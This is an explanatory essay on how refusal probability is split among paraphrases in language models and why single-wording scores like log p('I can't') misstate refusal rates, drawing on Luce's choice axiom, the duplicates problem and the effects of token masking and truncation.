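# How probability splitting among paraphrases distorts safety measurements of language models

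## One behaviour, many wordings

Safety evaluations of language models estimate how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, such as refusing or complying with a request for help with a weapon. A common shortcut is to measure the probability the model gives to one wording, such as a reply beginning "I can't", and use it as a proxy for the whole behaviour. But a model can refuse in many different wordings, and its probability of refusing is the total over all of them. The probability of any one wording therefore depends both on how likely the model is to refuse and on how its refusals are split among wordings. If the split changes, the measurement can change even when the model refuses exactly as often as before, or stay the same while refusals become rarer.

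Most of this is arithmetic, and following it takes only a few facts about how language models produce text.

### From logits to phrases

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

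p(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

where u_i is the logit of token i. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to 7.49, so the probabilities come out at 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Since the probabilities must sum to one, no token can gain unless others lose.

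The model usually writes text by sampling. It draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a phrase is the product of its token probabilities, each taken given the prompt and the tokens already written. Suppose that after a harmful request a model assigns probability 0.9 to "I", 0.7 to "can't" after "I", and 0.5 to "help" after "I can't". The phrase "I can't help" then has probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315. (Real tokenisers often split "can't" in two.) Each further token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one, so extending a phrase can never make it more probable. The probability of "I can't" here means the probability that the reply begins with those words, whatever follows.

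### Wording families

"I can't help with that" and "Sorry, but no" are different strings with different probabilities, but for most purposes they are the same behaviour. A wording family, written F, is the set of outputs that count as one behaviour. The research literature calls it a semantic equivalence class. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) gives the example of "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris". A model may split its probability between these two sentences without any uncertainty about the fact.

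The family probability P(F) is the sum of the probabilities of all wordings in the family. *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software* (2025) argues that this sum is the quantity of interest, because probability properly attaches to concepts and many strings can express one concept equally well. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) uses the same construction under the name "semantic cell". For refusal, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of openings that includes "I cannot", "I'm not able" and "It is not appropriate". Any such list omits some refusals, so its total is a lower bound on P(F), provided that the listed openings lead only to refusals and that no entry is the beginning of another, which would make the sum count some replies twice.

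Evaluators partly decide which wordings belong to the same family. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) acknowledges that its working test for sameness of meaning is not strictly transitive, so no unique set of classes exists, though the cases inspected were usually clear. Refusals are harder to classify than statements about capitals. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) labelled responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using a rubric with four types of refusal and five of compliance, including selective refusal and compliance with a disclaimer. Human and automated labels still agreed closely on a check of 100 responses (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.934).

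This kind of labelling produces a judged rate, which is the fraction of sampled full responses that a person or classifier marks as showing the behaviour. Habibi and colleagues generated responses to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and found that 32.0% were refused. A judged rate estimates P(F) without a list of the wordings, if the judge is accurate and the responses are sampled according to the model's own probabilities.

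The second proviso is easy to overlook. Evaluators often sample at a lowered "temperature", dividing the logits by a number below one before the softmax, which favours tokens that are already likely. Suppose four refusing first tokens have probability 0.15 each and a single complying one has 0.40. A temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales these probabilities, so refusal drops from 0.60 to 0.36 only because its probability was split across more tokens.

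A single-wording score uses the probability of one chosen token or phrase to represent all wordings of the behaviour, so it requires no sampling. Habibi and colleagues use log p("I can't") to measure a model's tendency to refuse. They report that this phrase accounts for about 88% of the refusals in their labelled data. Because the apostrophe can be either of two characters, they had to add the probabilities of both versions of the phrase.

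### What a single wording measures

The within-family share of a wording w, written q(w), is the fraction of the family probability that this wording holds:

q(w) = p(w) / P(F)

Multiplying both sides by P(F) gives p(w) = P(F) × q(w), and taking natural logarithms gives

log p(w) = log P(F) + log q(w)

This identity assumes nothing about how the model works. The share q(w) is the conditional probability of the wording given that the model refuses, and the identity holds for any wording that belongs wholly to the family. The first term on the right measures behaviour and the second measures phrasing. When the prompt or the model version changes, the score changes by the change in log P(F) plus the change in log q(w), and we cannot tell from the score alone how much came from each.

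Linguists face a related difficulty when they use probabilities to test a model's grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability of a sentence as depending on how probable its message is and on whether the sentence expresses that message grammatically. GPT-2, a small model, assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Hu and colleagues therefore compare sentences with nearly the same message, so that the message term cancels. A safety evaluator needs to keep the message and cancel the form. Hu and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, which sets q to one in the notation used here. That assumption fails badly for refusals, which can be worded in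 many ways.

If n wordings are equally likely, each has a share of 1/n, and log p(w) = log P(F) − ln n. The score sits ln n below the truth. Take a model that refuses a certain request with probability 0.8:

| Equally likely wordings | Family probability | Probability of one wording | Its logarithm | Shortfall (ln n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.69 |
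| 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 2.08 |

A perfect judge with enough samples would report 0.8 in every row. The table assumes that the family's total probability stays at 0.8. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a property of some models of choice, however, an added wording would also take probability from unrelated answers.

Errors of this size can reverse a comparison between models. The model in the last row refuses 80% of the time but scores 0.1, while a model that refuses 20% of the time, always in the same words, scores 0.2. The errors can also hide a change in a single model. If its refusal rate falls from 80% to 40%, but it now uses one wording instead of splitting refusals evenly between two, its score stays at 0.4.

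Wordings rarely have equal shares of their family's probability. The most probable of n wordings must hold at least 1/n of it, so a score based on that wording underestimates log P(F) by at most ln n. A score based on a wording picked by habit, or carried over from another model, can underestimate it by any amount. Even a low share does not distort a comparison between two conditions if the share q is the same in both, because log q cancels and the difference in scores equals the difference in log P(F). A single-wording score therefore needs a stable share. The 88% that Habibi and colleagues report would lower the score by only 0.13 on the log scale if it held for every prompt, but it is an average over a dataset, so there may be prompts on which the model hardly ever refuses with "I can't".

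Measuring a shorter wording can capture a larger share of a behaviour's probability. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) uses only the first token. In sampled answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, Llama-3.1-8B began 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other responses with "I". *SDialog* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the related Llama-3 8B, which gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26.

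A short wording can also match responses that are not refusals. Only about a tenth of the responses that Epifantsev and colleagues collected were refusals, so the 1.7% applies to a much larger group than the 99.5%, and by their counts roughly 13% of the responses opening with "I" were not refusals. The 99.5% is probably an overestimate, because they identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I can't", and could have counted a reply like "Sorry, but no" as a non-refusal.

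Length also causes problems in the other direction. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) computes a summed refusal probability over a list that includes "I'm sorry" and the Swahili "Samahani", and notes that the sum favours short phrases. To compare languages, it therefore takes the single best-scoring refusal and divides its log-probability by its number of tokens. This makes long and short phrases easier to compare, but the result is again a score for one wording and still includes log q.

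### Paraphrases of the prompt

Other research varies the wording of the request. In *When Safety Blocks Sense*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 supposedly harmless prompts grouped into clusters of paraphrases, to find cases where a model accepts one phrasing and refuses a near-equivalent. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused just under 5% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals and only 0.4% of Qwen's passed the study's threshold for conflicting with accepted near-equivalents.

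Rewording a prompt changes the input, and the model's decision may really change with it. Splitting among output wordings happens with the prompt held fixed, and it can distort a score even when the model's behaviour is perfectly consistent. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), named for the way wordings of one answer compete for limited probability, also distinguishes sensitivity to inputs from the form of possible outputs. The two effects can occur together. A reworded prompt may shift P(F) and also tilt the model towards a different style of refusal, and a score based on a single wording would mix the two.

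### Why evaluators read token probabilities

Despite these problems, researchers use single-wording scores mainly because computing them takes less computation than measuring judged rates. To measure refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, Epifantsev and colleagues sampled ten responses of up to 256 tokens to each of 3,668 questions. Calculating the probability of the first token takes only one pass through the model per question.

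The first token position carries a lot of information. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) trained a simple classifier on first-token probabilities from about 3,000 chats, and it distinguished refusals, greetings, thanks and ordinary answers with at least 99.4% accuracy on three small models. But the classifier used the probabilities of all the tokens at that position, so its success only weakly supports measuring a single token there. The shortcut is also harder to apply to models that reason at length before answering, because their first token begins the reasoning. Kainan and Zychlinski got around this by inserting an empty block of reasoning, so they measured these models without the reasoning that normally precedes a reply.

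Token probabilities are also continuous, whereas ten samples can only give rates in multiples of 0.1. When Epifantsev and colleagues switched off ten of the network's attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text), the probability of "I" on multiple-choice questions rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ten samples per question would barely show this shift on any one question. Estimating a probability of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 9,900 samples.

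Finally, a log-probability has a gradient. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce −log p of the correct next token. The same calculation shows how each parameter affects log p("I can't"). A judged rate can't be differentiated directly, because sampling a token and labelling a response are both discrete steps. Researchers who want to trace a refusal back to particular training examples therefore have a strong incentive to choose a phrase and differentiate its probability.

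All of this requires access to the probabilities. For the closed models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Kainan and Zychlinski could obtain only those of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so an evaluator can't read the probability of a wording whose first token ranks below the top 20.

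## Independence of irrelevant alternatives and the duplicate-option objection

The table of equally likely refusals in the previous section was based on splitting, in which a new wording of a refusal takes probability only from the existing refusal wordings. Under dilution, the new wording takes probability from every option in proportion to that option's probability, so the total for refusal rises. Psychologists and economists argued about which of the two to expect long before language models existed, using examples about buses, recordings and cups of coffee. The formula they argued about is the same as the softmax.

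### Luce's choice axiom

R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, developed his choice axiom in the book *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). It concerns a person who chooses from a set of options and does not always make the same choice. Write P(a | S) for the probability that the person picks a from the set S. If T is a smaller set within S, and T contains a, the axiom requires that

P(a | S) = P(a | T) × P(T | S)

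where P(T | S) is the probability that the choice from S falls somewhere in T. If a diner orders a single dish, the chance of soup from the full menu equals the chance that the order is some starter, times the chance of soup from a menu of starters alone.

Luce proved that when every option has some chance of winning every two-way choice, the axiom holds exactly if each option i has a positive strength v_i such that

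P(i | S) = v_i / Σ_j v_j

with the sum running over the options in S. Softmax is this formula with v_i = exp(u_i). The strengths are unique only up to a common multiple, as Yellott (1977) notes in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. Logits have the same freedom, since adding a constant to all of them multiplies every strength by the same factor and leaves the probabilities alone.

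The odds between two options now take two lines to work out:

P(a | S) / P(b | S) = (v_a / Σ_j v_j) / (v_b / Σ_j v_j)

= v_a / v_b = exp(u_a − u_b)

The softmax sum cancels when we divide one option's probability by another's, so the odds between them don't depend on the other options. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In Jurafsky and Martin's toy vocabulary, the odds of "all" against "the" are exp(1.2 − 0.9), or about 1.35. If we delete "your" and "that", the two remaining probabilities rise to 0.57 and 0.43, but the odds are still 1.35.

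The converse also holds. If the odds between any two options never depend on the other options, we can give one option a strength of 1 and define the strength of every other option as its odds against that one. Luce's formula then follows because the probabilities sum to one.

Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, as choice theorists usually state it, is about which options a rational chooser may pick, whereas Luce's condition of the same name is about how often each option is picked.

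### Debreu's objection

The economist Gérard Debreu gave a counterexample in his 1960 review of Luce's book. A listener choosing between a recording of Debussy's string quartet and one of Beethoven's eighth symphony picks the Debussy with probability 3/5. The listener also picks the Debussy with probability 3/5 over a second recording of the symphony, by the same orchestra under another conductor, and is indifferent between the two Beethovens. These choices fix the strengths at 3 for the Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven, so Luce's rule implies that the listener picks the Debussy with probability 3/7 when offered all three. Under the rule, adding a second recording of the same symphony makes a listener who usually picks Debussy over Beethoven usually pick Beethoven.

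A later version of the example uses buses, and Evans and Prokopenko (2021) work through it in *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs*. A traveller takes the car with probability 1/2 and a blue bus with probability 1/2. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical, and the traveller does not care about colour. Under IIA, the odds of car against blue bus must stay at one to one. The odds of blue against red are also one to one, so each option gets 1/3, and the car's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The sensible answer, as Evans and Prokopenko point out, is that the car stays at 1/2 and each bus gets 1/4. The error grows with the number of duplicates, and with nine colours of bus, Luce's formula gives the car a probability of 1/10.

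Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) call this the duplicates problem and regard it as the main shortcoming of Luce's model. The problem arises only when some options have more duplicates than others. Yellott imagines a person who chooses between coffee, tea and milk, first with one cup of each on offer and then with k identical cups of each. The chance of ending up with coffee should presumably be the same both times, and under Luce's formula it is, because k multiplies every term and cancels. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak describe a case with unequal numbers, a tray with one cup of tea and two of coffee, in *Probabilities of choices among very similar objects*, a 1963 experiment on this question.

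In general, if option i comes in n_i identical copies and option j in n_j, Luce's formula gives

P(any copy of i) / P(any copy of j) = (n_i / n_j) × (v_i / v_j)

so the factor n_i / n_j measures how far duplication has tilted the choice. For a language model the two numbers could easily be far apart. There are dozens of ordinary ways to decline a request, and often only one way to begin a particular line of code.

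### Independent and shared errors

Economists reached the same formula from a different starting point, and their derivation shows what goes wrong with the buses. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed that each option produces a fluctuating impression in the chooser's mind, and that the chooser picks whichever impression is strongest at that moment. In the language of economics, option i has utility

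U_i = V_i + ε_i

where V_i is a fixed value and ε_i is a random error, and the person picks the option with the highest U_i. Daniel McFadden turned this into a practical statistical method, under the name conditional logit, in work that includes *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972). By his own account, in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976), the approach grew out of Luce's theory and Jacob Marschak's, and a problem about how officials select highway routes prompted it.

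To get Luce's formula, the errors must be independent and must follow the extreme-value distribution, for which P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)). Yellott gives a short proof, building on a result of Holman and Marley. An error of this kind can be written as ε_i = −ln Y_i, where Y_i is an exponential random variable with mean 1, the standard model of a waiting time. Put v_i = exp(V_i). Then U_i = ln(v_i / Y_i), so the option with the highest utility is the one with the smallest Y_i / v_i. That quantity is itself a waiting time, for an alarm that goes off at rate v_i. The chance that alarm i goes off before all the others is

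∫ v_i exp(−v_i y) × Π_{j≠i} exp(−v_j y) dy = v_i / Σ_j v_j

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The first factor is the density for alarm i going off at time y, and the product is the chance that every other alarm is still silent. Yellott also proved that with three or more options, no other distribution of independent, identically distributed errors always reproduces Luce's rule. The same derivation gives an exact way to sample from a language model: add an independent extreme-value error to each logit and take the token with the highest total.

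When the red bus is added, independent errors give it its own random draw, so bus travel has two chances to have the highest utility. The larger of two independent extreme-value draws has the same distribution as a single draw shifted up by ln 2. Luce's formula therefore treats the addition of a bus that differs only in colour exactly as if the utility of bus travel had risen by ln 2.

But the errors stand for things like rain, a full car park or a late start, and these affect both buses equally. On a morning when the traveller leans towards the blue bus, the red bus is just as attractive. If the two errors are identical, adding the second bus doesn't make the traveller any more likely to take a bus, and the probability of choosing the car stays at 1/2.

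The mistake is assuming that the errors are independent, not choosing the extreme-value distribution. If the errors are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, whatever it is, three equally valued options must get 1/3 each by symmetry. Hausman and Wise (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model that allows correlated errors.

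McFadden wrote in 1976 that choice probabilities with correlated normal errors were easy to calculate for three options, took a lot of computation for four or five, and were impractical to calculate for more. The logit formula needs only a sum. Nested logit is a compromise that lets options in the same group share part of their error and takes less computation than the model with correlated normal errors.

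### Elimination by aspects

In *Elimination by aspects*, Tversky (1972) abandoned the idea that each option has a single overall strength. In his theory, an option is a set of weighted aspects, such as "cheap" or "no parking needed". The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. This repeats with the remaining options until one is left. An aspect that all the remaining options share eliminates nothing, so the chooser can ignore it.

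For two options the result is simple, and Frank Restle had arrived at it in 1962. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give his formula as

P(A | {A, B}) = a / (a + b)

where a is the total weight of the aspects that A has and B lacks, and b is the total weight of those that B has and A lacks.

Let A be the car and B the blue bus, and add a red bus B′ with all the same aspects as B. The first aspect picked belongs to the car with probability a / (a + b), in which case it eliminates both buses. Otherwise it belongs to the buses and eliminates the car. No aspect distinguishes the two buses, so we can assume the chooser picks between them by tossing a coin. The car's probability is still a / (a + b), and the buses divide b / (a + b) equally, so adding the red bus reduces only the blue bus's probability.

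Most real duplicates are imperfect, and the theory also covers these. Suppose A has a total weight of 1. Options B and C also have a total weight of 1 each, of which they share an amount s, and neither has anything in common with A. The distinct aspects on offer then weigh 1 for A, s for the shared part and 1 − s for each of the two private parts, which makes 3 − s in all. So the chooser picks A with probability 1 / (3 − s):

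| Weight shared by B and C | Probability of A | Probability of B or C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The top row of the table gives Luce's answer and the bottom row gives Debreu's. When no two options share an aspect, picking an aspect also determines the option, so elimination by aspects reduces to Luce's rule. Two paraphrases of a refusal would presumably fall in the lower half of the table, if this theory applied to them at all.

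Kohli and Jedidi (2015) connected the two theories more closely. They derived elimination by aspects by giving independent extreme-value errors to the aspects, and showed that the logit model is a special case. On this account, both theories use the same kind of randomness, but one attaches it to options and the other to aspects. A perfect copy of an option adds a new random draw if each option has its own error, but not if each aspect has one error shared by all the options that have it. *On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme value models* describes a related link, in that both kinds of model can relax IIA by nesting similar options together in a tree.

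### The two predictions in log-odds

Probabilities are an awkward scale for comparing the theories because the size of the effect depends on the options' starting probabilities. Under Luce's rule, adding a perfect copy of B lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.33, but from 0.9 only to 0.82. On the log-odds scale, the change is the same for any starting probability.

Before the copy B′ arrives, the log-odds of A against B are ln(v_A / v_B) under Luce's rule. Afterwards the probabilities are v_A / (v_A + 2v_B) for A and v_B / (v_A + 2v_B) for each of B and B′. This gives

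ln[P(A) / P(B)] = ln(v_A / v_B)

ln[P(A) / (P(B) + P(B′))] = ln(v_A / v_B) − ln 2

Under elimination by aspects the log-odds start at ln(a / b). Afterwards A still has a / (a + b), while B and B′ have half of b / (a + b) each, so

ln[P(A) / P(B)] = ln(a / b) + ln 2

ln[P(A) / (P(B) + P(B′))] = ln(a / b)

| Change in log-odds when B′ arrives | Luce's rule (dilution) | Elimination by aspects (splitting) |
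|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0 | +ln 2 (about +0.69) |
| A against B and B′ together | −ln 2 (about −0.69) | 0 |

With n identical versions of B in place of two, ln n replaces ln 2 throughout.

Suppose a model is equally likely to comply or to say "I can't", and an evaluator tracks the log-odds of "I can't" against complying. Then "I won't" is added as another possible answer. Under dilution, the score stays the same, but the refusal rate rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Under splitting, the score drops by 0.69, which looks like a serious loss of caution, but the model refuses as often as before. In both cases, the change in the score is 0.69 lower than the change in the log-odds of refusing in either wording.

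The final probabilities alone are not enough to distinguish dilution from splitting. When the two refusals are equally likely, each holds half of the family probability, so the two rows of the table differ by ln 2 either way. To tell dilution from splitting, we need to compare these probabilities with those from a case where the duplicate is absent or very unlikely.

A language model's vocabulary is fixed, but a token effectively joins the set of options when its logit rises from a very low value to match another token's. If the other logits stay where they are, the result is dilution, as Luce's rule implies. If the logits of "I can't" and "I won't" both end up ln 2 below the old logit of "I can't", their strengths add up to the old strength and the result is splitting. A softmax can produce either pattern, depending on what the network does to the logits, so only tests on actual models can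 show which one occurs.

### Where the axiom holds

Debreu's recordings and the buses are thought experiments built to make IIA fail. How often it fails for real people depends on the task. Exploring Economics' *The quirks of human decisions* summarises Tversky's own experiment, in which elimination by aspects did better than the simpler constant-odds model when people chose between gambles or between applicants, but worse when they judged numbers of dots. This fits the theory reasonably well, since gambles and applicants have several features that can overlap, while the dot patterns differ mainly in one quantity. So the objection gives little reason to distrust IIA for options that are truly distinct.

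The axiom is also useful where it holds. If people pick a over b at odds of 3 to 1, and b over c at 2 to 1, they must pick a over c at 6 to 1, so there is no need to run the third comparison. A weaker consequence, called weak stochastic transitivity, is that anyone who usually picks a over b and b over c will usually pick a over c. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) check this and other consistency principles against the experimental record in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*.

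IIA also lets an analyst ignore most of the options. McFadden considers travellers who choose both a destination and a means of transport, which can produce an unmanageable number of combinations. Under the logit model, the choice of transport among people going to one destination also follows a logit formula, so the analyst can study it separately. McFadden notes that this depends on IIA and does not hold for choice probabilities in general. If the errors are correlated, leaving out options can change the form of the model for the rest.

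Luce came to defend the axiom mainly as a standard of rational choice. Looking back in 1977, he called it "a canon of probabilistic rationality". *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise by proving that a chooser satisfies Luce's axiom exactly when two conditions hold. First, the options with any chance of selection must be the best ones under some consistent preference, which is Arrow's condition. Second, when the set of options shrinks, the probabilities among those best options must follow the ordinary rule for conditional probability.

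This does not seem to answer Debreu's objection. A traveller who takes the car half the time, however many colours of bus are available, violates Luce's axiom without being irrational. The theorem shows that the axiom coherently extends Arrow's condition to probabilities, but a chooser can have good reasons not to follow the axiom when some options are copies.

A better reply is that the example miscounts the options. The traveller has two, car and bus, and the axiom holds if we describe the choice that way. Debreu anticipated this reply in his review and asked how far one could go in redefining the options before the axiom became a tautology. Redefining them is easy for buses, because everyone agrees that colour doesn't matter. It is harder for replies such as "I can't help with that" and "I can't help with that, but here is some general background", because evaluators may disagree about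 whether these are the same behaviour.

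## Whether a language model splits or dilutes

The duplicates problem compares two sets of options, one with the red bus and one without it. A language model writing freely has only one set, because its vocabulary is fixed, so no duplicate is added.

Engineers sometimes add tokens to a trained model, which can cause severe dilution. *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* describes how the default settings of the Hugging Face software give each new token a small random vector, which puts its logit close to zero. If pretraining has left the logits of all the existing tokens far below zero, the new token gets nearly all the probability after almost any text. The odds between the old tokens stay the same, as IIA requires, but their total probability falls to almost zero. This results from poor initialisation, and further training on text that contains the new token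 should correct it.

### How training divides probability

Training reduces the average of −log p, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that after a certain kind of request, 30% of the replies in the training data begin with "I can't", 30% with "Sorry" and 40% with "Sure". The best-fitting probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If everyone who wrote "Sorry" had written "I can't" instead, the best fit would be 0.6 and 0.4. "Sure" gets 0.4 either way, because having more ways to refuse doesn't change how many people comply. A well-fitted model should therefore split the probability of refusing among the different phrasings.

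Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*. They duplicated every token in a 16,000-token vocabulary and chose either copy with equal probability at each position in the training text. A model that counted words would split perfectly, since the counts of the two copies add up to the original count. A neural network has to learn from the data that the copies are equivalent. After adding the two copies' probabilities together, they measured a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 22.7, compared with 21.9 for a model trained without duplicates. Training on 15% less data raised perplexity by about the same amount.

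They also trained a model with only half the vocabulary duplicated, which allows a direct comparison with dilution. Where the duplicated words held half the probability, the other words would have lost a third of theirs if each copy had kept the strength of the original. Their surprisal, −log p, would have risen by about 0.41. It actually rose by an average of 0.012 for the untouched words and 0.018 for the duplicated ones with both copies counted. The untouched words therefore lost only about 1% of their probability, and the duplicated words lost slightly more, whereas dilution would have made them gain.

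These were small models, with about 100 million parameters, and the copies were perfect. Natural near-duplicates such as "now" and "Now" were less interchangeable, and merging them made the models' predictions worse. Different wordings of a refusal are probably more like "now" and "Now" than like perfect copies. People write "Sorry" and "I can't" in somewhat different circumstances, so a well-fitted model will divide probability between them differently from prompt to prompt, even among prompts it refuses equally often.

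For whole answers, the evidence comes from research on calibration, which is the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that training should fit the total probability of each meaning as well as the probability of each token. For example, a model might give its favourite answer, such as "Paris", a total of 70% across all wordings, on questions where its favourite answer is right only 60% of the time. Scaling down every wording of that answer would then reduce the training loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such rescaling would reduce the loss. It is a conjecture that training finds these improvements, but a plausible one when the model can tell in advance roughly what it will answer.

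To test it, they sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and compared the size of the largest group with its accuracy. Nearly all the base models (those trained only to predict text) were well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or a full sentence. This is weaker evidence against dilution than it looks, because right and wrong answers to a trivia question probably have similar numbers of wordings, so the duplication would cancel out even under Luce's rule.

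A larger gap in the argument is that most models that refuse requests have had further training, which rewards preferred responses instead of fitting text. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a version of Mistral 7B trained on human preferences was badly calibrated, while the base model and a version fine-tuned by ordinary text prediction were better calibrated. But bad calibration is not the same as dilution. In the usual idealisation, preference training multiplies the probability of each response y by exp(r(y)/β) and renormalises, where r is the reward and β sets the penalty for drifting from the original model. If every refusal earns the same reward, training multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, so their total probability depends on how much they had to begin with, not on how many wordings shared it. A reward that favours one stock phrase would raise both that phrase's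 share and the total probability of refusal.

If a model gives "I can't" a probability of 0.3 and refuses 60% of the time, an evaluator who treats the 0.3 as its refusal rate is mistaken. The difference between the two numbers is not a fault in the model, regardless of how it got its probabilities.

### Removing tokens after the softmax

Dilution does occur when software deletes tokens from a finished softmax. If S is the set of permitted tokens, the usual procedure is to set every other probability to zero and divide by what remains:

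p(i | S) = p(i) / Σ_{j in S} p(j)

The network has already computed its logits, so it has no chance to respond to the deletion, and IIA holds by construction.

Suppose the model begins its replies with "I can't", "Sorry" or "Sure", with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and a developer bans "Sorry" because users find it annoying. The remaining probabilities sum to 0.7.

| | "I can't" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Refusal rate |
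|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 60% |
| "Sorry" banned, rest renormalised | 0.43 | 0 | 0.57 | 43% |
| Model trained on text without "Sorry" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 60% |

The last row assumes that the people who wrote "Sorry" would have refused using different words. Deleting "Sorry" instead divides its 0.3 between "I can't" and "Sure" in the ratio 3 to 4, so over half of it goes to compliance. More generally, if a ban removes a fraction d of the refusal family's probability and nothing else, it multiplies the odds of refusing by 1 − d. Here d is one half, so the log-odds fall by ln 2.

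The 43% figure is correct as the share of refusals among the original model's replies that don't begin with "Sorry". But a developer who bans a word to get rid of a verbal habit presumably wants the model to make the same decisions in different words, and 43% is a poor estimate of how often it would then refuse.

Banning a token later in the reply instead shifts its probability only to replies that begin the same way. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) describe how software forces a model to produce valid code or structured data by masking forbidden tokens at each step and renormalising. They note that this is widespread in commercial systems and distorts the model's distribution. Suppose a model begins with "I" with probability 0.6 and "Sure" with probability 0.4, and that after "I" it writes "can't" with probability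 0.9 and "would" with probability 0.1. If we ban "can't", the model still begins with "I" 60% of the time but must then write "would", so the probability of "I would" rises from 0.06 to 0.6. If we instead sample complete replies and discard those with "can't", "I would" makes up 13% of the rest (0.06 / 0.46).

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that the difference arises because exact conditioning has to weight each token by the chance that an acceptable reply will follow it. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the probability left after masking at a given step the "feasible mass". In this example, the feasible mass after "I" is 0.1, so renormalising multiplies the remaining probabilities by ten.

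Step-by-step masking moves a banned token's probability to replies that share the same text before that token, whatever they mean. If "cannot" were also a likely continuation of "I", banning "can't" there would mostly produce refusals with "cannot". Banning "Sorry" moves probability to "Sure" because both are possible first tokens.

Evaluators also delete tokens without thinking of it as a ban. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. Both then renormalise. Suppose "Sure" has probability 0.40 and six refusing first tokens have 0.14, 0.12, 0.10, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07, and that the first token settles whether the reply is a refusal:

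| Sampling rule | Refusing tokens kept | Probability kept | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 6 | 1.00 | 60% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 5 | 0.93 | 57% |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 4 | 0.85 | 53% |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 2 | 0.66 | 39% |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 1 | 0.54 | 26% |
| Top-k, k = 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0% |

The model is the same in every row. Truncation lowers the rate of whichever behaviour has its probability spread over more tokens, which need not be refusal. In the Llama models discussed earlier, nearly all refusals began with "I" while harmless replies had more varied openings, so truncation there could raise the refusal rate.

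A third form of deletion is the score renormalised over two chosen tokens, such as p("I can't") / [p("I can't") + p("Sure")]. This is arithmetically the same as banning the rest of the vocabulary. In the running example it gives 0.43 again, for a model that refuses 60% of the time. Let a be a wording from family A and b a wording from family B. Then

ln[p(a) / p(b)] = ln[P(A) / P(B)] + ln q(a) − ln q(b)

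so renormalising removes the distortion only if the two wordings hold equal shares of their families. It also hides how much probability the chosen tokens had. A model that gives "Yes" 0.02 and "No" 0.01 scores 0.67 for "Yes", though 97% of the time it would have started with something else.

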